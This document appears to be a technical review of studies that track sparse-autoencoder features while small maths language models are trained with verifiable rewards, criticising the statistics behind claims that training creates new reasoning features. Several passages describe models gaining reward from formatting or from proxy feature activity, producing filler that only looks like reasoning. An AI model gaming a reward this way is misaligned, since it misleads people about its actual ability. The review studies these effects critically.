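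If the test was an ordinary t-test on the five early scores, it was weak. With five values, the mean must exceed 1.24 times their standard deviation to differ significantly from zero. The test would miss a feature whose true early score equalled one standard deviation about 60 per cent of the time. If that feature's score then tripled, it would count as new, although training had only reinforced it.

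The study uses another rule to find features specific to one level of difficulty. It trained separate models on easy problems, which the base model solved in all eight attempts, on hard problems, which it solved in none, and on the medium problems in between. A feature counts as emerging only on the hard problems, for example, if it meets these conditions:

- In the model trained on hard problems, the Spearman correlation between its ReasonScore and the training step is above 0.55.
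- In the same model, its gain from early to late checkpoints is in the top 0.5 per cent of all features.
- In each of the other two models, the correlation is below 0.30 and the gain is at most half as large.

Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the values, so it equals 1 whenever the score rises at every checkpoint, however small the rises. The rule therefore also needs a condition on the size of the gain. The rule selected 5 features for easy problems, 4 for medium and 35 for hard.

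None of these conditions concerns a feature's starting score. A feature that already scored high would pass if its score rose enough, so the rule cannot separate new features from reinforced ones. The plots cannot separate them either, because they show each score relative to its own early mean, which puts every curve near zero at the start.

The conditions on the other two models have the same weakness as a non-significant early score. A correlation of 0.29 would count as flat, but with 29 independent checkpoints its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.59. The true trend could therefore be as strong as the one the rule requires in the model trained on hard problems. To show that a feature rises more in one model than in another, researchers should test the difference between the two gains directly.

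| Study | Early condition | Condition for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-difficulty study, 13 features | Not significantly different from zero | Significantly positive at the end |
| Sample-difficulty study, difficulty-specific features | None | Correlation above 0.55 and gain in the top 0.5 per cent, with weaker trends in the other models |
| Du and colleagues | None | Large drift, or correlation with the training reward |
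| Stecher and colleagues | Not alive, and no match at the previous checkpoint | Fires on at least 0.5 per cent of tokens |

The cutoff that Stecher and colleagues use concerns the starting level, but it doesn't account for sampling error. On 20,000 tokens, it classifies a feature as alive if it fires 101 times but not if it fires 99 times. If a feature's true rate is 0.5 per cent, its count would vary by about 10 between samples, so chance alone determines whether it is classified as alive.

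### What chance produces among 24,576 features

The numbers below are calculated from the size of the sample-difficulty study's dictionary and are not results from the study. They assume that no feature's activity really changed and that the checkpoints are independent.

| Rule | Chance that an unchanged feature passes | Features expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any single test at the 5 per cent level | 0.05 | 1,229 |
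| All five late scores above all five early scores | 1/252 | 98 |
| Correlation with step above 0.55 over 29 checkpoints | about 0.001 | 25 |
| Gain in the top 0.5 per cent | fixed by the rule | 123 |

If part of the dictionary is dead, the expected numbers fall in proportion. The last row differs from the others because a top-0.5-per-cent rule always selects 123 features, whether training changed thousands of features or none. The rule can therefore rank features but cannot show that any of them changed.

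Rank tests use only the order of the scores, which limits how small a p-value they can give for the second row. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into five early and five late ones, so even a perfect separation has a one-sided p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004. That would be convincing for one feature chosen in advance, but it is far too large for a search of the whole dictionary.

Researchers usually deal with such searches by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features they report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

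$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{M}$$

Here *q* is the false discovery rate that researchers will tolerate, and they report the *k* features with the smallest p-values. With *q* = 0.05 and 24,576 features, a list of 13 features requires the thirteenth p-value to be at most 0.000026. A rank test on five early and five late checkpoints cannot produce a p-value that small. Perfect separation gives the test's minimum p-value, and at that value the procedure would report nothing unless at least 1,951 features separated perfectly.

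Combining criteria reduces the number of features that pass by chance, though it is hard to say by how much. If the correlation and the gain were independent, the expected number for each model would be 24,576 × 0.001 × 0.005, or about 0.1. But a feature that happens to rise steadily will also tend to have a large gain, so the expected number is somewhere between 0.1 and 25.

The conditions on the other two models remove few features that pass by chance. A feature with no trend has a 94 per cent chance of a correlation below 0.30 in a given model, and an 89 per cent chance of staying below that threshold in both. The conditions mainly remove features that rise in all three models, which are the ones most likely to reflect a real effect of training.

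On these assumptions, chance could account for all of the 5 easy and 4 medium features. The 35 hard features exceed 25, but this is weak evidence that most of them are real. The study reports that the hard group shifts more in sync than the others, and features that move together pass or fail together, so a single chance movement could add dozens at once. The study interprets some of the hard features and calls the rest "most likely statistical artifacts".

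The hard model's count may also be high because its scores moved further overall. In the study's single-problem training runs, the hard example moved the model much further from its starting point than the easy and medium examples did. If all of the hard model's scores vary more, more of its features will gain at least twice as much as they do in the other models, even if none of them is related to difficulty.

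### Successive checkpoints resemble each other

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, but the calculations above treat the 29 checkpoints as independent draws. If an update happens to raise a feature's activity, the next checkpoint inherits the rise. Statisticians call this similarity between neighbouring values autocorrelation, and it can make trends appear where there are none.

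Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, applied the Mann–Kendall test to simulated series with no trend, in which each value was 60 per cent of the previous one plus fresh noise. This standard trend test compares how many pairs of values rise over time with how many fall. At the 5 per cent level, it should find a trend in 5 per cent of such series, but it found one in 18.3 per cent of series with 10 values and 20.0 per cent of series with 50. Applied to 24,576 unchanged features, those rates would give between 4,500 and 4,900 false trends instead of 1,229. Spearman correlation has the same problem because it also depends on how the ranks line up with time.

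A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, is worse. Nelson and Kang (*Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, 1983) found that if you fit a straight line to a random walk with no trend, time seems to explain about 44 per cent of its variance, however long the series is. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, above the cutoff of 0.55.

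This gives a rough minimum for the number of features that pass by chance. Because the explained share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it can average 44 per cent only if at least a fifth of walks have a correlation above 0.55 or below -0.55. Half of these correlations are positive. If all 24,576 features followed random walks, at least 2,400 would therefore pass the correlation condition, about a hundred times as many as with independent checkpoints.

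Real features probably fall between these cases. Random changes to the weights accumulate as in a random walk, but the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference copy limits how far they go. Part of the noise also comes from measurement and does not carry over to the next checkpoint. Researchers can use the changes between checkpoints to estimate where a run falls.

Those changes also allow a stricter test of a rise. Suppose a score rises by 0.28 over the 28 intervals between 29 checkpoints, an average of 0.01 per interval. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average is 5.3 times its standard error, and a random walk would almost never produce such a rise. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the average is only 1.8 times its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.045. A Spearman correlation could be high in both cases.

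The sample-difficulty study reports that the scores of its 13 features "rise monotonically". If each score rose at all 28 intervals, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a random walk equally likely to rise or fall at each interval would do so about once in 268 million tries. This argument does not apply if the phrase describes only the general shape of the curves. In either case, a steady rise is evidence of change but does not show that the feature started near zero.

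Hamed and Rao's version of the Mann–Kendall test corrects for autocorrelation by widening the expected spread of the statistic according to the correlation between neighbouring values. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) recommends it for detecting early warning signals when data are limited. *A spatial duration-augmented framework for drought persistence* (2026) tests drought records from many locations, applying this correction to those with significant autocorrelation, and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on another set of tests across many series. Testing a dictionary of features poses a similar problem, with features in place of locations.

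Romano and Tirlea propose a different correction, which rescales the statistic and compares it with its values on shuffled copies of the series. In the simulation above, it found false trends in 3.5 per cent of series with 10 values and 5.2 per cent of those with 50. It was less reliable when neighbouring values tended to alternate, and in one such case it found false trends in 19.2 per cent of series. It also assumes that a series without a trend keeps the same distribution throughout, so it does not cover random walks, which spread out over time.

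Du and colleagues select features whose mean activation rises and falls with the training reward. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), a review of spurious regression, explains that unrelated series can seem related if they drift or trend. Reward usually rises during training, so any feature that drifts upwards will correlate with it. Du and colleagues found the same kind of formatting features whether they selected by reward or by drift. This agreement gives some support to their description of those features, but both selections use the same run, so they are not independent evidence that reward caused the growth.

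### A sounder procedure

Researchers with a frozen dictionary and a full set of checkpoints could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the rules before looking at any curves. These include the measure of activity, δ, the minimum rise, and which checkpoints count as early and late.

2. Divide the prompts in two. Use one half to find candidates and keep the other for testing them. The features with the largest gains on any set of prompts are partly those whose noise happened to point upwards, and on fresh prompts that part of the gain disappears on average.

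3. Resample the test prompts to get confidence intervals. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as before, recalculate the early and late activity, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 90 per cent of the results gives the interval for the equivalence test. Each draw should use the same prompts at every checkpoint, so that differences between prompts cancel out of the gain.

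4. Apply the three tests to each candidate and control the false discovery rate over the list of candidates. With 50 candidates, a report of 13 new features needs a thirteenth p-value of at most 0.013. Testing the whole dictionary at once would lower this to 0.000026, which is far more demanding. To reach it, a feature with a given margin would need about six times as many prompts as it would for a single test at the 5 per cent level.

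5. Simulate random walks to see how many features the whole procedure would find by chance. For each interval between checkpoints, toss a coin and reverse every feature's change if it lands tails. Add up the resulting changes from the early values, apply the selection rule, and count the features that pass. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range to compare with the real count.

6. Train again with other seeds, encode every run with the same dictionary, and keep the features that pass in each run.

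The resampling must draw whole prompts, because tokens in the same solution are correlated. Suppose 500 prompts each produce a 300-token solution, and any two tokens from the same solution have a correlation of just 0.01. The variance of the mean is then about four times as large as it would be for 150,000 independent tokens, and the standard error is twice as large. Resampling individual tokens would therefore make the intervals too narrow.

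Resampling also fails for a feature that never fires in the early checkpoints. Every resample consists of zeros, so the interval has no width, which makes it seem certain that the feature is inactive. Researchers should instead use the upper confidence limit on the firing rate of a feature that never fires, which is about 3/*n* for *n* prompts.

Each coin toss in the simulation must apply to all features at once. This preserves correlations between features, so the simulation shows how often a whole group would pass by chance. If the rule compares models trained on different problems, each model needs its own tosses. If the simulated runs produce 20 features on average and the real run produces 35, more than half of the 35 could be due to chance. The simulation can be too strict because it treats measurement noise as if it accumulated, so it works best with many prompts, which reduce that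 noise.

Training on shuffled rewards gives another comparison, since a feature that also appears there cannot have come from learning correct answers. The shuffled run in *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* has only three checkpoints. Three values have only six possible orders, so even a feature that rises at every checkpoint has a p-value of 1/6. A shuffled run needs as many checkpoints as the real one to be useful for testing trends. Studies that retrain the SAE at each checkpoint would also need the null-step control.

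### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

A large set of prompts can show precisely what happened in one training run, but not whether the same training would produce the feature again. The order of the problems and the random choices in the model's answers differ between runs, so a different seed could strengthen different features.

The effect on a feature's estimated gain is easy to calculate. If researchers train *R* models and test each with *P* fresh prompts, the variance of the average gain is

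$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prompt}}^2}{R\,P}$$

More prompts reduce only the error from variation between prompts. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs and 1.0 between prompts, one run with 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.14. Using 10,000 prompts lowers it to about 0.10, the minimum for one run, while five runs with 100 prompts each lower it to 0.06. One run also gives no estimate of the spread between runs, so intervals based on its prompts will be too narrow for any general claim about training.

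Extra checkpoints from the same run do not show how much results vary between seeds. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example from a network that learns to play the video game Pong. With each of three seeds, one layer had 14 active units after 5 million training steps. By 30 million steps the counts were 11, 7 and 5, and they stayed the same at later checkpoints, up to about 1.6 billion steps. The first seed alone would provide more than a dozen checkpoints with 11 active units, and no sign that another seed would give 5.

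Language models trained from the same base model probably differ less than these networks, because they start with the same weights. But luck still matters a lot on hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 8 per cent of the time. Different runs can therefore get reward signal from different hard problems and learn from different solutions. This makes the result that most needs repeating the set of 35 features specific to hard problems. A simple check would be to train several models on the same hard problems with different seeds, then analyse them as if each had been trained on a different level of difficulty. Any feature that appeared specific to one model would be a false positive.

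A few extra runs would remove most chance findings. If a feature without a real trend has a 10 per cent chance of passing in each new run, it has a 1 per cent chance of passing in both of two runs. On average, fewer than one of 35 such features would pass both.

Du and colleagues report that their main findings hold for several datasets and reinforcement learning algorithms. This supports the general result that training mostly strengthens a small number of formatting features. A claim about one particular feature would require all the runs to share a dictionary. Repeating runs should be feasible for models of this size. The sample-difficulty study trained 30 models on one problem each, so repeating its main run with a few other seeds would have added little work.

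## Features reported as new in training on mathematics

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) makes the most direct claim that RLVR builds new features. It reports 13 features that the base model supposedly lacked, all for reasoning behaviours. Training on the hardest problems reportedly produced the most new features and the smallest gain in accuracy.

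### Easy, medium and hard problems

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model already specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Each step used 128 problems and eight solutions per problem, so the 58 steps of the main run were about one pass through the training set. The feature analysis covers 29 checkpoints, one for every second step.

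The researchers sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of eight attempts the base model got right, which is only a rough measure of difficulty. If the base model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, it still has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight, and the problem then counts as hard. Training on the hard set depends on problems like this, which the model can sometimes solve, because GRPO provides no training signal when every solution in a group fails.

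The study defines medium problems in two ways. In the appendix, they are problems the model solved between one and seven times, but in the main text they are problems it solved at least once, which includes all the easy ones. It is unclear which definition applies to the feature analysis.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems after training on each group, in per cent.

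| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.91 | 36.13 |
| All | 37.63 | 46.68 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 |

Training on medium problems alone gave slightly better results than training on the full set for both models. Training on hard problems raised the smaller model's score by one point and lowered the larger model's score below its starting level. The feature analysis concerns the smaller model.

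### The 13 emerging features

The 13 features come from the run on all problems. Their ReasonScores start near zero and end clearly positive. The study interprets four of the features from the passages where they fire most strongly.

| Feature | Where it fires | The study's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1521 | "The final answer is", followed by a boxed answer | Summarising the answer |
| 21354 | The start of steps such as "Identify the condition" or "Determine the angles" | Breaking a problem into steps |
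| 17778 | "we can write", before a new equation | Constructing mathematical expressions |
| 13012 | "test", "using", "start" and "by" | Actively working towards a solution |

The other nine appear in the study's plots without a description, so the claim about new behaviours rests on these four.

The study contrasts the 13 features with "universal" features, which grew regardless of which problems the model trained on. It describes the universal features as existing ones that training amplified, with basic roles such as defining variables, marking conclusions and linking causes. It does not list or count them. It cites a table for their content, but that table covers the whole dictionary and counts the kinds of token on which features fire most strongly.

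The two groups are hard to tell apart by content alone. "The final answer is" also marks a conclusion. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on one problem at a time and found that medium problems strengthened feature 1411, which fires on "Multiplying", "substituting" and "Simplifying", and feature 19772, which fires on "we", "find" and "solving". The researchers present both as reinforced, although they closely resemble features 13012 and 17778. If the model already had one feature for solution verbs, a second may be a finer division of an old behaviour. Comparing the early activity of all four features would help settle this.

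The four features also look narrower than those the dictionary was designed to encourage. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) introduced this type of SAE because ordinary SAEs often learn concepts tied to single tokens or very local patterns. In the sample-difficulty study, the Temporal SAE had about as many features that fire most strongly on reasoning keywords as an ordinary SAE did (2,875 versus 2,837). The largest relative change was in features for structural tokens, which rose from 217 with the ordinary SAE to 989 with the Temporal SAE.

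### Did training build them from scratch?

The study argues that the 13 features were inactive at the early checkpoints, which would mean that training did more than reweight existing circuits. This argument relies on ReasonScores, which can be near zero even for an active feature, and it has other weaknesses.

Calling a feature new is a claim about the base model, but the series of checkpoints starts at step 2. Each step splits its 128 problems into two batches, so the model had gone through about four weight updates by then. The checkpoints that define "early" run to step 10, or about 20 updates. The lack of a base model checkpoint probably matters little for features that were still near zero at step 2, because they are unlikely to have been prominent in the base model and then faded within four updates. It matters more for the cohort as a whole, since a feature that rose sharply during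 the first two steps would look active from the start and be excluded. The researchers had both the base model and the dictionary, so including step 0, as Du and colleagues did, would have taken little work.

Two of the four interpreted features respond to set phrases. Feature 1521 fires on a sentence that presents a boxed answer. The default prompt for Qwen's mathematics models, quoted in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), already asks the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released base models with versions trained by RLVR. On two sets of mathematics problems, 96 to 97 per cent of the outputs with a readable answer contained a box, for both base and trained models. Lyu tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, not the 1.5-billion one, but the smaller model probably boxed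 many of its answers too.

The exact wording could still have been new. However, three of the sample-difficulty study's examples of failure on hard problems contain nearly the same sentence, "the final answer is" followed by a box, though it is unclear which checkpoint produced them. Also, GRPO could not strengthen the sentence until the model had generated it at least once.

Format can greatly affect this model's accuracy. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained it with a reward for the format and length of its solutions, without checking the answers. Its average score on three problem sets rose from 27.1 to 43.5, compared with 43.1 after training with a reward for correct answers. A feature for the closing sentence could therefore grow during training while accuracy rises, without the model gaining any new ability to reason.

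*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) compared rewarding format alone with rewarding the correct answer to one problem. Both led the model to box its answers about equally often, but rewarding correctness gave a score 7.4 points higher on MATH-500, so something besides boxing improved. Feature 21354 is a more promising candidate for this improvement because it fires where a solution divides a problem into parts. But "Determine the angles" is also a common heading, and a model can learn to write headings without planning any better.

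The researchers report no ablation of the 13 features, so the features might only track how the model words its solutions. The study calls them "new reasoning capabilities", which implies that they have some effect. An ablation could test for an effect, though it would not show whether the features were new.

The evidence supports only the claim that, over 58 training steps, 13 directions from the final model's dictionary came to respond more selectively to a chosen set of reasoning words. Some of these directions may have been new, but the study did not include the tests that would distinguish new directions from ones that were dormant or already active on all kinds of text.

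### Features specific to one level of difficulty

The researchers also looked for features that rose in one training run but not in others. They interpreted these features with the logit lens, which lists the tokens that a feature's direction promotes.

| Training problems | Features | What the interpreted features promote |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | Words for transformation, equality, satisfied conditions, remainders, multiplication, definitions, odd numbers, patterns, rotation, uniqueness and partition |
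| Easy | 5 | One feature: "Lemma", "claim", "formal", "indeed" |
| Medium | 4 | One feature for "forth" and "us", and one for part of a Chinese question template |
| Hard | 35 | Five features: implication, assumption, achievability, strengthening a condition, and maximising |

The study does not explain how the 26 features from the run on all problems relate to the 13 emerging ones. It names 11 of the 26, none of which is among the four it interprets from the 13. If the researchers used the same selection rule throughout, the 26 rose in the full run but stayed fairly flat in the runs on easy, medium and hard problems. That would be odd, because the full set consists of those three groups. Mixing the groups could have effects that no group has alone, but differences between runs could produce the same pattern.

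The five hard features that the study interprets promote words common in proofs. For example, feature 2665 promotes "implies", "conclude" and "necessarily", feature 450 promotes "denote" and "assume", and feature 4657 promotes "achievable" and "constructions". The study concludes that hard problems involve elements of advanced reasoning that easier ones never do. It dismisses the other 30 as probable statistical artifacts because they promote rare tokens or raise the probability of any token only slightly.

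Without those 30, the comparison is between five interpretable hard features and one easy one, instead of 35 and 5. Even five may not be unusual for this dictionary. At least 2,875 of its 24,576 features, or 12 per cent, fire most strongly on a reasoning keyword, so 35 features drawn at random would include about four of them. This estimate is rough because it uses the tokens that features fire on, not the tokens they promote. A better test would apply the logit lens to the 35 hard features and to several random sets of 35, and have someone label them all without knowing which set came from the hard run.

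Hard training had quite different effects in the study's other experiments. When the researchers examined individual solutions, they found that it had strengthened features for connecting words, the letters that label points in geometry, and LaTeX subscripts. In the experiments on single problems, it most strengthened feature 24299, which fires on words such as "Therefore", "so" and "it", and feature 3169, which fires mainly on "is". The researchers call this filler that makes text look like reasoning. Hard training could have strengthened both proof vocabulary and filler, but the proof vocabulary stands out only after someone has picked 5 features from 35.

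### Why more new features came with less improvement

The rule for selecting features may explain much of the imbalance. It keeps a feature only if the feature rises in one run and not in the other two. If easy and medium problems teach the model similar things, the same features will rise in both runs and count as specific to neither. A run that changes the model differently from the other two will have more features counted as specific to it, even if no more features rose in that run overall. The imbalance would be greater if the medium set included the easy problems.

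The count also excludes features that training weakened. According to the sample-difficulty study, training on hard problems suppressed more reasoning features than training on easy or medium ones. When the researchers trained on single hard problems, activity fell steadily in feature 212, which fires on the equals sign when a calculation produces a number. It also fell in feature 2812, which fires on the first word of answers such as "There are 9 such numbers". A model that gains a few features for proof vocabulary but loses some of its routine for finishing calculations could easily score worse.

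The features a model gains and loses depend on which solutions happened to earn a reward. On a hard problem, the only correct solution in a group may have reached the right number by a shortcut or a mistake, and GRPO gives every token in it a large advantage. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes part of the advantage's size to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all solutions fail. A single correct solution among eight gets an advantage 2.65 times as large as a correct solution in a group where half succeed. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, the ratio would be 1.75.

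The results of training on a single problem depend heavily on luck. The researchers trained ten models, each on a different hard problem. Three never learned to solve their problem. The other seven ended with a reward of at least 0.98, but their average accuracy on the five test sets ranged from 26.0 to 39.8 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for the base model. High reward on a hard problem is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something useful, and new features that appear alongside it are no more reliable as evidence.

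Medium problems carry less of this risk because the model already solves them in ordinary ways. The model can also learn more from them. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the variance of success, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a problem with success rate *p*. This variance is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

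The sample-difficulty study's experiment with rewritten problems supports the same conclusion. The researchers rewrote each hard problem by hiding one of its numbers and supplying the answer. The egg problem, for example, would become "Tim buys *z* dozen eggs at 50 cents each and pays 18 dollars. What is *z*?" Training on the rewritten problems gave an average accuracy of 36.9 per cent, about five points more than training on the originals. The mathematical relations were the same, but the model could reach the answers more often. The rewriting also produced up to two new problems for every number in the original, so some of the gain may have come from greater variety.

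### Using reasoning features to guide training

The researchers then used the features as a training signal in Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), a method that changes GRPO in two ways.

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. RFGO gives more weight to tokens that come before or within sentences where the reasoning features have changed. For each sentence *k*, it averages the activations of the reasoning features in the current model and in the reference model, and adds up the absolute differences:

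$$D_k = \lVert \bar{z}_k^{\,\theta} - \bar{z}_k^{\,\mathrm{ref}} \rVert_1$$

It subtracts the solution's mean from each *D*<sub>k</sub> to get a centred value, written with a tilde. A token in sentence *k* then gets the weight

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{r=k}^{K} \gamma^{\,r-k}\, \tilde{D}_r\Big),\ 0.8,\ 1.2\Big)$$

Here *K* is the number of sentences, γ makes distant sentences count for less, and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose three sentences have differences of 1, 2 and 6. Their centred values are −2, −1 and 3. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the sums are −1.75, 0.5 and 3. The weights are 0.84, 1.05 and 1.2, where the last has been reduced from 1.35. In a correct solution with an advantage of 1.73, tokens in the three sentences would receive weighted advantages of 1.45, 1.82 and 2.08.

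The weight depends on how much the features changed, not on the direction, so a sentence where reasoning features weakened gets as much weight as one where they strengthened by the same amount. In a wrong solution, the same weighting gives the largest penalty to the sentence where the features changed most.

RFGO's other change applies when all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, and ordinary GRPO therefore learns nothing. RFGO replaces the equal rewards with a proxy reward, the average activity of the reasoning features over the solution's *n* tokens, with weights ω based on their ReasonScores:

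$$R^{\mathrm{RFGO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j} \omega_j\, z_{t,j}$$

When every answer in a group is wrong, training would favour the wrong solutions with the most reasoning-feature activity. If GRPO normalises these rewards as usual, even tiny differences between them have a large effect. For example, if four wrong solutions score 0.50 and the other four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the group had been correct. The researchers acknowledge that feature activity is only a proxy and could reward text that merely resembles reasoning. They keep the checker's rewards whenever those differ within a group, but this safeguard doesn't apply when every answer is wrong.

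The study reports an average accuracy of 38.40 per cent for RFGO, 36.67 for training on all problems and 30.91 for training on hard ones. These comparisons need caution because the study's tables are inconsistent. The row for hard training matches the base model's scores in the appendix on all five test sets, but the appendix gives hard training an average of 31.88. The appendix also gives training on all problems an average of 37.63, which would cut RFGO's lead over it from 1.73 points to 0.77. RFGO's lead over training on medium problems is only 0.32 points.

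Differences of this size could be due to chance. RFGO solved two more of the 30 AIME problems than the full-data run in the same table, and those two problems account for 1.33 of the 1.73-point difference. The three models that never learned to solve their one hard problem should hardly have changed during training, yet their averages ranged from 31.2 to 33.1. The best model trained on a single hard problem scored 39.8, higher than RFGO. Two scores also appear to have been miscopied. Almost every score on the AMC test set corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 83, but RFGO's 44.56 and the appendix's 50.76 for full-data training do not.

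Even a clear gain would not show that the 13 features were new or that they help the model reason, because RFGO uses a larger set of reasoning features and the researchers report no version with randomly chosen features. They also don't test the token weights and proxy rewards separately, and it is unclear whether RFGO trained on all the problems or only the hard ones. Its dictionary comes from the end of an ordinary training run, so that run must finish before the one RFGO is meant to improve can start.

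Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, describe a related method that avoids some of these problems. They train the SAE before reinforcement learning starts and then freeze it. They compare each token's SAE features with those of tokens in other solutions to the same problem. A token gets extra credit if it resembles tokens in correct solutions more than tokens in wrong ones, so the checker determines which features count as good. The SAE adds no extra credit if all the solutions are right or all are wrong.

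Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three base models and report improvements over the matching standard algorithms of up to 6.63 per cent on mathematics and 5.57 per cent on programming. Their dictionary was trained before the reinforcement learning, so its training did not include any direction that arose later. SAE features can therefore help guide training even if none of them is newly acquired.

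## Studies that find existing features strengthened

Most studies conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens features the base model already had, makes them more prominent or gives them new effects, though the 13 features that reportedly rose from near zero are an exception. Du and colleagues (September 2026) make the most detailed case for this view, using Fixed-SAE Track, which encodes activations from the base model and 12 later checkpoints with one frozen dictionary.

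### A small change near the output

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. A solution earned the reward only if its final number was correct and appeared inside answer tags or a LaTeX box. Of the 12,288 features in the dictionary, only about ten changed substantially. The table shows the drift of four of them in three training runs.

| Feature | Fires on | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE |
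|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4974 | Arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| 11240 | The start of a new reasoning step | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| 9724 | The edges of LaTeX formulas | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| 924 | Things and units named in the problem | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Every feature in the table moved in the same direction in all three runs, though by different amounts. Across four algorithms, the drifts of all features in the dictionary had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The runs were more alike in which features they weakened than in which they strengthened. Between GRPO and REINFORCE, the lists of most suppressed features overlapped by 0.61 and the lists of most amplified features by 0.28. In a base model specialised in mathematics, many of the suppressed features fired on faulty text, such as malformed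 characters, stray code and endless line breaks.

The change was largest near the output. With a separate SAE for each layer, the largest drift was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. The final overlap with the base model's active features was 0.716. If Du and colleagues calculated this prompt by prompt, about 27 of the 32 active features stayed the same on a typical prompt. About 86 per cent of the amplification came before step 50, so 11 of the 12 intervals between checkpoints cover only the remaining 14 per cent.

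These results show a small change, but they do not establish that every amplified feature existed before reinforcement learning, because drift does not show where a feature started. Du and colleagues also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its solution and features for layout are likely to be prominent. About half the variance is unexplained and there are no results from the synthetic test, so their conclusion that training mostly draws out existing abilities rests largely on tests of behaviour.

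### How much of the gain was formatting

Du and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires the correct number inside the required tags. Format-blind accuracy requires only the correct number. In one example, the base model worked out that the answer to a word problem about DVDs was 7 but left out the tags, so it failed the strict test. The trained model wrote almost the same arithmetic and included the tags.

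They then steered the base model with the directions of the amplified features:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Format-blind accuracy | Share of answers in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base, steered at strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Base, steered at strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Base, steered at strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

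The published confidence intervals imply a test of 120 problems. Reinforcement learning raised the number of strictly correct answers from 6 to 21, but the number of correct answers in any format rose only from 33 to 37. Strict accuracy is roughly the product of accuracy in any format and the rate of wrapper use. That product rose from 0.025 to 0.164 with training, and would have reached 0.147 if only wrapper use had improved. Formatting therefore accounts for at least 87 per cent of the rise.

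Steering at strength 10 raised strict accuracy by 0.142, compared with 0.125 for reinforcement learning, a difference well within the margin of error. The abstract states that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the paper does not show the calculation, and the figures in the table give 114 per cent.

The steering was applied at layer 27, the last or second-to-last layer of a 28-layer model, so at most one later layer can respond to the added direction. Steering there mainly makes tokens such as operators, line breaks and answer tags more likely. It is a good test of whether these features produce the new format, but it cannot show whether training changed the calculations in earlier layers.

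Prompting gives better evidence that the base model already had some of the ability, because it does not change the weights. Du and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompt, which raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0 per cent without examples. The prompt therefore produced 97 per cent of the gain from training, so the base model already had almost all of the ability needed for that gain. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, which was 36 per cent of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4 per cent. The rest of the MATH-500 gain needs another explanation. Training could have improved how the model uses existing features, or it could have created new ones.

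### An arithmetic set that the model needs

Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in calculation rather than layout. A feature had to be highly active in the base model's rare correct solutions, respond more to hard mathematical prompts than to trivial ones, grow during training on several problem sets, and be prominent late in a solution.

Ablating the resulting set of arithmetic features in the trained model lowered format-blind accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. The model still wrote what looked like structured reasoning, but it corrupted the numbers. Ablating a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008, and ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Ablating the arithmetic set also did little harm on tests of logical deduction or general knowledge. In further runs with four algorithms, accuracy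 on GSM8K fell by between 0.34 and 0.37, about three times as much as in the first test. The paper does not explain the difference.

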